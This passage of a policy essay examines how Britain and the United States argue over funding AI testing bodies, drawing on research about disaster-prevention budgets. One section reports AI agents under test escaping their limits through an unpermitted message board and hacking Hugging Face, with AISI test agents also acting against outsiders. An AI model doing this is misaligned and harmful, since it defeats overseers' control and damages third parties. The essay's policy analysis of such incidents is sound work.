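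In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) tested whether people still support prevention when taxes are mentioned. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

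Respondents then rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had declined to spend more to avoid those tax rises and cuts. Spending more on prevention raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with only 1.5 points for relief.

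So support persists when people hear that someone will have to pay. But the researchers did not tell them how large the tax rise was or which programmes the governor had cut, and people accept cuts to unnamed programmes more easily than cuts to the local hospital.

Real ballot measures do specify an amount of money. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which legislators asked voters to approve a measure solely for disaster preparedness. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislators referred to voters. In Texas, they approved $800 million for flood mitigation. The sample is small, though, and about eight of the 11 would have passed at the general rate. Legislators may also have chosen moments soon after a disaster, and several measures relied on bonds, which spare voters an immediate tax rise. Still, voters who cared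 only about relief would have rejected more of them.

The surveys and the election results are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Everyone in the governor experiment knew what the governor had spent, but few people know what their county has spent on flood control. Fox and Van Weelden's model depends on this kind of ignorance. Gailmard and Patty's model fits the surveys less well, because respondents rewarded the governor who spent more and did not find the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief. However, people may be less suspicious of an imaginary governor than of a real one.

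Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that state legislators thought their constituents cared more about disaster relief than preparedness, when the public was equally interested in both.

### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

Pandemic budgets tend to rise after an outbreak and fall as people stop thinking about it, a pattern that health experts call the cycle of panic and neglect. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the main federal grant for state and local health preparedness in the United States reached $940 million in 2002. By 2017 it had fallen to $667 million. In 2023, after a pandemic that had killed more than a million Americans, it was $735 million, less than half the 2002 amount after adjusting for inflation.

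Congress provided much larger sums at short notice in emergencies, including about $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion for Zika in February 2016. Congress approved $1.1 billion that September, and in the meantime officials had to divert money meant for Ebola.

The cycle continued after Covid-19. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. In January 2025 the health department awarded the drug company Moderna about $590 million to speed up its work on vaccines, including one against the bird flu then spreading among American dairy cattle, but it cancelled the award in May under a new president. The department also moved to withdraw about $11 billion in Covid-era grants to states and other recipients, though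 courts blocked part of this. The White House proposed ending federal grants for hospital preparedness. In August the department began winding down 22 other vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

Fading memory does not explain all of this. The department said it doubted the safety and effectiveness of mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the cancelled projects. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Costly mistakes* attributes American underpreparedness to irrational decisions and interest-group politics, but part of the cycle could be reasonable. An outbreak is evidence that the risk is higher than people thought, and some equipment only needs to be bought once. These reasons can justify a peak in spending, but not a 15-year decline in the regular budget for trained staff.

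Politicians also have reason to fear a false alarm. In 1976 President Ford launched a campaign that vaccinated about 45 million Americans against a swine flu, but the flu never spread widely. Some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis, and critics ridiculed the effort.

Interest in prevention can fade quickly, even among people who have suffered a disaster. Healy and Malhotra cite surveys from New Orleans, where levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Late in 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The later survey asked for one priority instead of two, which explains part of the drop but probably not most of it.

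### Rose's prevention paradox

In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different problem with a confusingly similar name, the prevention paradox. A measure can bring a large benefit to a population but offer little to each person who takes part. Suppose ten million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease this year, and changing their diet would halve it. If they all did so, 500 fewer people would die. But each person's risk would fall by only 1 in 20,000, and almost everyone would gain nothing from the change.

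Rose's paradox is a problem of motivation, and it would remain even if everybody knew exactly how many lives the diet saved. The prevention problem is the difficulty of knowing whether prevention worked, and it can occur without Rose's paradox. For example, a firm that would bear the full cost of a rare explosion at its own factory has every reason to prevent one, but it may never learn whether its precautions did so.

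AISI has both difficulties, although Rose's is milder for a tax-funded body than for a campaign to change people's diets. Its budget is about 95p a year for each person in Britain, and nobody has to be persuaded to take part. But nobody gains enough from it to campaign for it either, whereas patients will march in the street to save a hospital threatened with closure.

### Which findings apply to AI testing

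The voting studies are the least useful guide because a body that costs 95p a person will not decide an election. Its budget depends mainly on ministers, officials and legislators, and on what they expect to be blamed for. There is also no large relief programme for AI disasters for voters to reward instead of testing.

Fox and Van Weelden's model fits better, because AISI prepares for rare catastrophes and the public sees little of its work. Ministers can get credit for announcing a new institute or a larger budget, but very little for making sure that a company has fixed a flaw AISI found, although that may matter more. If the model is right, AI testing is likely to get more money for visible announcements than for routine follow-up after tests.

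Like Gailmard and Patty's suspicious voter, people may suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products sound powerful, or testing bodies of exaggerating them to get money. The trust experiment suggests that it would help if the people who estimate the danger gained nothing by overstating it. An outside auditor with a fixed fee could check the most alarming results before a minister used them to ask for more funding.

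Ministers who see confidential test results resemble the incumbent in *To Act or not to Act?*, who knows more than the voters. A minister may restrict a model that the tests suggest is safe if the public takes bold decisions as a sign of competence, or do nothing about a dangerous model if the public admires calm. Publishing whatever results are safe to release would give voters more of the information that ministers have.

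It is harder to judge how much the novelty of the threat matters. Bechtel and Mannino found that experience of disasters did not make people keener on preparation. That is mildly encouraging for an AI testing body, since the main harm it is meant to prevent has never happened. But all their respondents knew what a flood was and could picture how a dam would stop it, whereas few people could say what an AI evaluation does.

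Polls show broad support for AI safety but reveal little about what people would pay for it. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI then developed more slowly. Slower development is a real drawback, but most respondents would not notice it in their pay. A more useful poll would have respondents choose between spending a stated sum, such as £66 million, on AISI or on something else, such as local policing, and would vary the sum between respondents. If support barely changed as the sum rose, as with the dam, a finance ministry could conclude that people like the idea but have no particular budget in mind.

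If AI follows the pattern of pandemics, money will be easiest to get just after something has gone wrong, as it was for AISI after the incidents of 2026. The institute's budget could then shrink over a few quiet years, and skilled testers would leave for AI companies. The institute could not quickly hire them back after the next incident.

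## How Britain has argued for funding its AI Security Institute

Britain has funded AI testing in three large steps: £100 million for a taskforce in 2023, £240 million for AISI in the 2025 Spending Review, and a further £120 million in October 2026. None followed a catastrophe. Ministers justified the spending with forecasts and changed their main argument over time.

### What the sums amount to

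Rishi Sunak's government announced the £100 million in April 2023 as initial funding for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. It wanted the money to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. When DSIT founded AISI that November, it promised to keep paying at the taskforce's 2024–25 rate for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. This condition is awkward because no one can see the harms the institute prevents.

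The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) includes the £240 million in the department's research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million that AISI reports, so the settlement roughly maintained the institute's budget.

The £120 million is harder to convert into a yearly figure, because HM Treasury called it "additional" without giving a period. Spread over the last three years of the settlement, it would raise AISI's average to £100 million a year. The Prime Minister's Office later announced a Budget total of £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £200 million is less than AISI's £240 million, so the two figures must count different things.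 Adding these announcements together would not show how much Britain spends on testing.

### Avoiding surprise

The argument in 2023 was that the government should not be surprised by what AI can do. This is the easiest of the official arguments to test, because a surprise shows up within months. Before each major model release, AISI could record how likely it thinks particular results are, such as the model finishing a given hacking exercise. An auditor could then score the forecasts.

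One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AISI gave an 80% chance to something that happened, it would score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while an outsider who gave it 50% would score 0.25. If AISI did no better over several dozen forecasts than outsiders who saw only public information, the argument would be false, because ministers could have had the same foresight for free.

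The public record is not encouraging. AISI underestimated how fast hacking ability was growing and did not anticipate how far the agents would go in its July test. In November the Prime Minister's Office said frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". But AISI's mission was only to minimise surprise, and ministers might have been further behind without the institute. Scored forecasts would show whether that is true.

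### National security

Ministers gave security as the reason for renaming the institute in February 2025. According to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the science secretary, Peter Kyle, argued that Britain could not have the prosperity it hoped for from AI without reducing the risks. The text reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. By Kyle's account, the government was changing its justification for the institute more than the institute's work, because the new name better described what the team had always done.

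Security is a convenient argument in a budget negotiation because the Treasury already accepts that officials can seldom put a price on it. Secrecy also makes security claims hard to check. The argument justifies a government tester only if the threat is real and the government can find things that private testers cannot.

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some of the increase may reflect victims getting better at recognising AI or becoming readier to report it. The reports are still some evidence of the threat, and the security argument would look much weaker if they had stayed flat while models improved. But even a real increase in attacks shows only a need for some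 kind of defence, which might mean repairing old government computers before testing new models.

To find out whether a government tester adds anything, AISI could give the same model to two equally skilled teams, only one of which has access to secret information. If both found the same serious flaws, the argument that only a government can do this work would fail. A parliamentary committee could examine the results in private.

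### Growth through public trust

By October 2026 the Treasury was leading with the argument that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. It also said its security package would give investors confidence and encourage firms to adopt AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, developed the argument in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It cited estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The committee put this at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, but warned that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it.

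AISI's £66 million is less than a fifth of one per cent of £38 billion, but the larger figure is the top of the range for AI as a whole. AISI deserves credit for a share of it only if testing makes people trust AI more and that trust leads them to use it more.

DSIT reports that the share of British businesses using AI rose from 10% in January 2024 to 25% in January 2026, while Britain had no law on frontier AI. In January 2026, the share was 49% in information and communication and 6% in transport. Firms in both industries have the same AISI, so something else must explain most of the gap, probably how useful AI products are in each industry.

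AISI is also badly placed to build trust, because it does not declare any system safe. Much of its published work describes weaknesses, and an honest report of a jailbreak should make readers more cautious. A minister who funds testing to build confidence will be tempted to prefer good news.

Researchers could test the argument that government testing builds trust by telling a randomly chosen half of a group of firms that a government institute had examined a product before its release, then asking all the firms whether they would buy it. If both halves gave the same answers, testing would not be producing trust. The argument would be stronger if it meant that AISI might prevent an accident serious enough to put people off AI for years, but it would then depend on valuing an accident that did not happen, which is the original difficulty.

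### Influence through early access

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and AISI is supposed to give Britain some influence over them. The journalist Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Burnham called AISI a "global asset" and is relying on it for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

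Early access lets British officials see AI models before release, but companies do not have to act on their advice. AISI's 17-day loss of access in September 2026 is only one episode, but it suggests that Britain has the least influence when the US government wants something different.

The argument would be false if developers could name no standard or release decision that AISI had changed, and if the G20 agreed to nothing that began as a British proposal. Companies may also influence AISI, since it depends on their invitations and so has a reason not to embarrass them. An outsider could check whether AISI publishes milder findings about companies that give it more access, although those companies may have safer models.

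### AISI in the science department's annual report

DSIT accounted for AISI's money in its report for the year to March 2026. The department's senior official, Emran Mian, cited AISI's tests of more than 30 models, its Trends Report, its access agreements and its more than 100 technical staff, and called it the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research. This covers AISI's outputs and claimed standing, but Mian did not say how many of the tests had led a developer to change anything.

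The report splits AISI between two departmental goals. The £240 million appears under "growth and prosperity", which has six indicators, including research spending and the number of new start-ups worth more than $1 billion. AISI's work appears under "technology you can trust", whose only indicator comes from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The survey asks adults about roughly 50 kinds of potentially harmful online experience. Researchers developed the list for a pilot survey in 2020, three years before AISI existed.

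The survey measures exposure to some harms, though DSIT acknowledges that part of the increase between 2021 and 2025 came from adding categories to the list. None of the department's indicators would have changed if AISI had stopped a biological attack in 2025.

The same report is much more precise about savings that officials can count. Consult, an AI tool that analyses public responses to government consultations, saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours on three of them. A finance official could compare that with the cost of the tool. AISI, whose annual cost is 330 times the amount Consult saved, has no equivalent figure.

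DSIT did not name advanced AI in any of its ten principal risks at the end of the year. The closest were disruption to public services and a failure to spot important technologies. DSIT described the ten as the most significant challenges to society and the economy as well as to its own plans, which are often the focus of such registers. It is odd for a department to spend £66 million a year studying a danger and leave it off that list.

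The report also includes an audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General, who checks government accounts for Parliament. Such an audit establishes whether the accounts are accurate and whether the department spent the money as Parliament intended. It doesn't assess whether the results were worth the cost. A published business case would be more useful for judging that, since it would state what the Treasury expected from the extra £120 million and by when. A commissioned review of AISI's risk assessment methods could establish whether the institute measures danger well, but not whether anybody acts on its findings.

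### The July incidents and the October increase

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the attack in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Several agents escaped the limits of the test by communicating through a message board they had no permission to use, then hacked Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI said the model behind the intrusion was internal and had never been on the market (The Next Web, 2026), so it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required the company to report the incident.

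Testing before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, and a company may never offer AISI a model it does not plan to sell. Later that month, agents in one of AISI's own tests also acted against outsiders.

Three months later, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million, equal to half of the four-year settlement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the funding alongside the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which it said had put pressure on governments to regulate. The Treasury published its plan the day after AISI reported on what had gone wrong in its own test. The timing fits the theory that visible harm secured funding that forecasts had not.

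But AISI had already won twice as much, £240 million, in 2025, before any of these incidents. October was also a normal time to announce new spending, because the Budget was due on the 28th. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The largest item under AI security in the Treasury's package was £165 million for protection against biological threats, part of it for a laboratory that AI companies are supporting with free use of their models. The July agents had hacked computers, so the incidents cannot easily explain the biological spending. Models had also become much more capable during the year, which could have justified a larger testing budget even if every test had gone smoothly.

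The most useful evidence would be AISI's funding requests. If officials were already asking for about £120 million in the spring, the incidents explain at most why the Treasury agreed, but they explain more if the request grew in August. The incidents probably helped, though the public evidence does not show how much. If they did help, AISI's budget grew partly because of an accident in its own test, so the increase does not prove that the Treasury thought the institute was succeeding.

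### Voluntary access and calls for legal powers

MPs began to worry about AISI's lack of powers soon after it opened. Before the 2024 election, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was concerned that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at a summit in November 2023. The next government said it would give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, which falls well short of giving it the power to compel them.

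In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The following April, Kanishka Narayan gave a similar answer in Hansard, describing AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions.

By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and they disagree. The committee wanted legal powers of access, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop a release.

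In the earlier chain of invented probabilities, AISI was responsible for the repair of 6% of serious flaws. Guaranteed access would raise that figure only to 7.5%. A power to block a release until the developer fixed the flaw might raise the chance of repair from 50% to 100%, which would raise the figure to 12%. On these numbers, the power to block a release would add 6 percentage points, four times as much as guaranteed access.

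Forcing developers to cooperate could also make testing worse. They now help AISI voluntarily, and a company under legal orders might hand over the model and nothing else. If that cut the chance of detecting a flaw from 50% to 30%, AISI's work would lead to the repair of 9% of serious flaws even with both powers. That is less than with the blocking power alone and full cooperation. The committee acknowledged that British law has limited reach over developers based in the United States and China. It recommended protecting the voluntary relationship as well as adding to it.

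MPs have also had trouble getting answers. In September, Onwurah asked the AI minister what rules there were for reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The delay may be due to the institute's difficult summer. But MPs cannot count the attacks that AISI has prevented, so questioning the people who run it is one of the few checks they have.

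### The move to the centre of government

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. The core of the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street are now both part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also includes an AI Taskforce. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser.

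These changes could make AISI's findings more valuable, because a test result is worth more if it quickly reaches somebody with the power to act on it. They could also make the institute harder to hold to account. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, warned that the government had spread AI policy so thinly across departments that nobody might be able to grasp it. The business department took on AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the culture department took the government's AI incubator. Ball thought it unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee day to day.

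Most parliamentary committees examine a particular department. Byrne's committee, which published the most detailed criticism of Britain's arrangements, examines the business department, but AISI is no longer part of that department or a science ministry. The institute's new position also gives the prime minister's staff more opportunity to influence what it publishes and when. DSIT's indicators revealed little about AISI, but the department did at least report the institute's work under a published goal, and MPs will need the Cabinet Office to do the same.

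### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, was much bleaker than the government's funding announcements. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate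 for much more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. He added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months. The Straits Times attributes that remark to the letter, but in the transcript Byrne published, the words are Burnham's own.

The letter weakens some of the official arguments for funding AISI. If safety techniques may fail on stronger models, AISI could find a serious flaw that the developer does not know how to fix. It would also be harder to claim that testing gives the public good reason for trust. But the letter strengthens the case for warning ministers early and for research into better techniques, which AISI also does.

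The Budget had raised AISI's funding a month before the directors' warning, so a testing body's financial interest in alarm is less likely to explain it. It is fairer to criticise the central warning as too vague to be wrong, since almost any future is consistent with a prediction that AI "could" outpace human control. The directors could make it testable by naming a measurement and a date, such as the share of a company's research that AI will be doing without human help by the end of 2027.

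On the day he quoted the letter, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for independent experts to check how developers manage risk. AISI's advice at least preceded a visible change in what the government did. But Burnham might have done much the same without the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote to him, and he told MPs that people in the AI companies were worried and thought intervention was necessary.

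## How the United States has argued over funding its AI testing centre

In 2026 American officials and legislators gave at least four different figures for CAISI's yearly budget: $10 million, $20 million, $28 million and $100 million. The congressman who proposed the largest admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. Meanwhile the centre took on more work, lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports.

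A federal agency's budget request goes through its department and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before the president sends it to Congress. The House and Senate each write a spending bill, then agree on a common text and pass it. The money becomes available once the president signs the bill.

### From $10 million to $28 million

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Of that, "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, which set a maximum for the testing centre but no minimum.

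For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for much more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's increase as $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's April *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the new total at $27 million. The difference is mostly an adjustment of about $0.95 million to NIST's whole AI budget, which the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists separately from CAISI's increase.

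NIST's total budget would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut is money for one-off projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget. Excluding those projects, the budget would still fall by 28%. AI was the only programme for which NIST requested an increase, while its quantum and biotechnology programmes would each lose about a third of their funding.

The increase would pay for 34 new posts at CAISI, including AI research scientists on $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Pay and benefits make up about a third of the extra money, and most of the rest is for contracts, services and equipment. NIST assumed that a quarter of the new staff time would be lost to vacancies in the first year, which is sensible because AI companies want to hire the same people. Even with the full increase, CAISI's budget would be about a third of its British counterpart's.

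### The House and Senate bills

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, excluding members' local projects. That is slightly less than the president requested and $119 million less than in 2026, so an increase for CAISI would mean less money for other laboratory work.

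The committee kept $175 million for a programme that the president wanted to abolish, NIST's manufacturing partnership, which is a national network of centres that advise small manufacturers. That is more than 17 times CAISI's allocation. A factory owner knows which centre helped the business and can complain to a member of Congress if it closes. CAISI has no comparable group of grateful voters, because nobody knows whether it has spared them a cyberattack.

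The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill text on 12 November. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST to help keep the United States at the forefront of AI and other fields, and does not mention CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also presents NIST's AI research as a way to make America more competitive.

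Negotiators were still working on a final version in November, while a stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so CAISI entered fiscal 2027 with roughly the same budget as the year before.

### Dominance first, threats second

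NIST begins its case for the increase with innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad, and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In the next sentence it adds cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and the study of Chinese models. This order may be tactical. NIST cites the president's AI Action Plan in the request, and officials who want more testers may find it easier to ask for them as part of a race with China than as protection against harms that have not happened.

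The argument from dominance is hard to check. American companies' share of AI sales abroad depends far more on price and quality than on a small testing centre, so a budget office would learn more by asking foreign buyers whether a CAISI evaluation had affected their choice than by tracking that share. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models could show whether the American lead is growing, but making those comparisons does not increase the lead.

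Of the extra money, $11 million is for "rapid testing" of American and foreign models. An auditor could easily check the speed by counting the days from when a company hands over a model to when CAISI delivers its findings, and by seeing how often the findings arrive before the model's release. Another $5 million is for research and published evaluations, which NIST says will promote AI that protects free speech and American values. NIST would have to define those values before anyone could check whether the money had promoted them.

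A budget office could test the security argument by asking how many serious flaws CAISI had found that the developer had missed and then fixed. It could also ask for a break-even figure. If the harm would cost $10 billion, an extra $17 million pays for itself by lowering the yearly probability of that harm by 0.17 percentage points. CAISI would then have to explain why its testers could reduce the risk by that much.

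NIST offered a simpler measure, the number of evaluation reports that CAISI publishes. With the increase, CAISI expects to publish eight reports in 2027 and 12 in 2029, compared with four and five without it. Over five years the increase would yield 31 more reports and, if Congress renewed it each year, cost about $80 million, or $2.6 million for each additional report. That figure overstates the cost of each report, because the money also pays for work that isn't published in reports. The larger problem is that the measure counts a report that nobody reads as much as one that leads a company to repair a dangerous flaw.

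### The April letter to appropriators

Twenty-six universities, companies and campaign groups wrote on 21 April to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and of the subcommittee that funds NIST. They asked Congress to increase NIST's funding, including for its work on AI. Like the administration, they stressed American competitiveness, but they also argued that measuring AI's risks would build public trust and protect people from harm.

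A three-part argument helps a coalition because a software company and a safety campaigner can sign the same letter for different reasons, and legislators of either party have a reason to agree. But the three aims can conflict. If CAISI reports a dangerous flaw, it may protect the public but reduce their trust in AI, and a company that delays a release to fix the flaw may lose sales to a foreign rival.

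A budget office would therefore need a separate check for each aim, since a single total for "responsible innovation" would let success at one hide failure at another. For competitiveness, it could ask companies whether they use NIST's test methods instead of developing their own, and how much that saves them. For trust, it could run the same randomised experiment with buyers that would test the British claim. For protection from harm, it would again have to rely on flaws found and repaired.

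The coalition did cite one result that officials can count: the wide adoption of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This is decent evidence that NIST can produce something people want, but weak evidence for the value of CAISI's testing, because NIST published the guide before the centre existed and an organisation can adopt a guide without becoming any safer.

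The signatories did not propose an amount for CAISI. They wanted Congress to give NIST more than the $1.85 billion it received in 2026, but more than a third of that was for lawmakers' local projects. Congress could therefore cut NIST's total and still spend more on testing AI.

### A bill without an agreed price

No law establishes CAISI, so an administration can easily rename it or change its purpose. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators would still decide each year how much to provide, and could provide less.

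The $20 million was twice CAISI's 2026 allocation but less than the president had requested for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the issue to endanger the bill.

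Obernolte's uncertainty is partly avoidable. Nobody can calculate how much harm CAISI will prevent, but its managers can estimate the cost of a given amount of work. Congress could ask them which models they would test, how thoroughly, and what they would leave out with a budget of $20 million, $28 million or $100 million. Legislators would then know what each budget would buy, though not whether the tests were worth the money.

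The committee's amendments gave the centre more work but left the $20 million unchanged. According to the House Science Committee's record, members voted to have the centre support standards for AI agents and study trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte withdrew a proposal to let the centre hire as many technical experts as its work required. The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the centre use a special hiring power for at most 15 experts, who could earn up to the vice president's salary.

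The same draft keeps testing voluntary and gives the director no power to regulate. Companies' information would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate them. These terms should make companies more willing to share their models, but they limit what the centre can do if a company refuses to fix a flaw, so the bill would probably do little to make repairs more likely.

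The draft would also require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. Those measures could improve on a count of publications if they included repairs. But the report would go to the House and Senate committees that write policy for the centre, not to the appropriators who set its budget. The law would expire after five years, and Congress would have to decide whether to renew it, presumably without being able to point to a disaster that the centre had clearly prevented.

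On the same day, the committee approved a separate bill for a voluntary national database of AI flaws and failures. NIST would set it up in consultation with the federal cyber defence agency. The database might eventually supply some of the near-miss data that CAISI lacks, though because reporting would be voluntary, some incidents would probably go unreported.

### More work on the same money

President Trump's order of June 2026 created a framework for government access to AI models before their release. American agencies were reviewing new models in September, so AISI lost access to them for 17 days. NIST submitted its funding request for CAISI in April, before the order, so the request is a poor guide to what the new work costs.

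If CAISI tests more models on the same budget, it has to test each one less thoroughly. With $4 million a year for running tests, for example, it could spend $500,000 on each of eight models but only $250,000 on each of 16. AISI has found that a model can seem much less capable when testers limit the computing power it may use. If CAISI saved money that way, it could test twice as many models but give false reassurance about some of them. It could instead test the most capable models thoroughly and leave the rest to their developers, but it would then have to admit that it had not examined every important release.

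The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April it lost a new director within days of his appointment, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published on 8 November. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre alongside his main job. Other staff have left too. A larger appropriation would not solve these problems quickly, because someone has to recruit the new testers and decide what they should test.

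Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics worry that political staff could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

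The best argument for the new arrangement, as for AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, is that findings may reach someone with the power to act. But the White House could also use that power to suppress them. If someone outside the White House kept a dated copy of each original finding, an auditor could later check whether the official version had changed.

In September Trump also asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. That job could fall to CAISI, but checking whether companies keep their promises would be another new task, separate from testing their models.

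### When the reports stop

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear whether CAISI stopped for national security reasons.

CAISI has good security reasons to keep some results secret, beyond the risk of handing attackers a working jailbreak. Some tests draw on classified information, and their questions alone could reveal what the government knows about a weapon. Naming a model that failed could direct attackers to it before the developer fixed the flaw. Companies might also stop volunteering their models if CAISI exposed weaknesses without warning.

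The silence undermines NIST's own funding case. The agency promised eight published reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. If CAISI publishes nothing, an appropriator who took that measure seriously would conclude that the extra $16 million had bought nothing, even if the testers had found dozens of serious flaws and companies had fixed them all. Without reports, outsiders cannot even tell whether the centre is doing much testing.

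Secrecy also protects bad work, because outside researchers cannot point out that a test was too easy, that CAISI gave a model too little computing power, or that the developer had already found the same flaw. If CAISI later asks for $100 million because its secret results are alarming, Congress will have to trust the people who would receive the money.

CAISI could publish a lot without helping attackers. Each year it could report how many models it tested, how long each test took on average, how many serious flaws it found and how many of those the developers had fixed. It could release fuller accounts after the fixes were in place. The argument for secrecy is weaker for models that anyone can download, because attackers can examine those themselves. A detailed report could still save them time, though.

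CAISI could give Congress its most sensitive results in private. The subcommittee that funds NIST also funds the FBI, so it has experience funding work that its members cannot discuss publicly. An auditor with a security clearance could check a sample of CAISI's claims against its files and the developers' repair records. This would give appropriators much better evidence than a count of reports. It would do less for public support, because voters would not hear about any harm CAISI had prevented.

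### Why OpenAI wants a stronger tester

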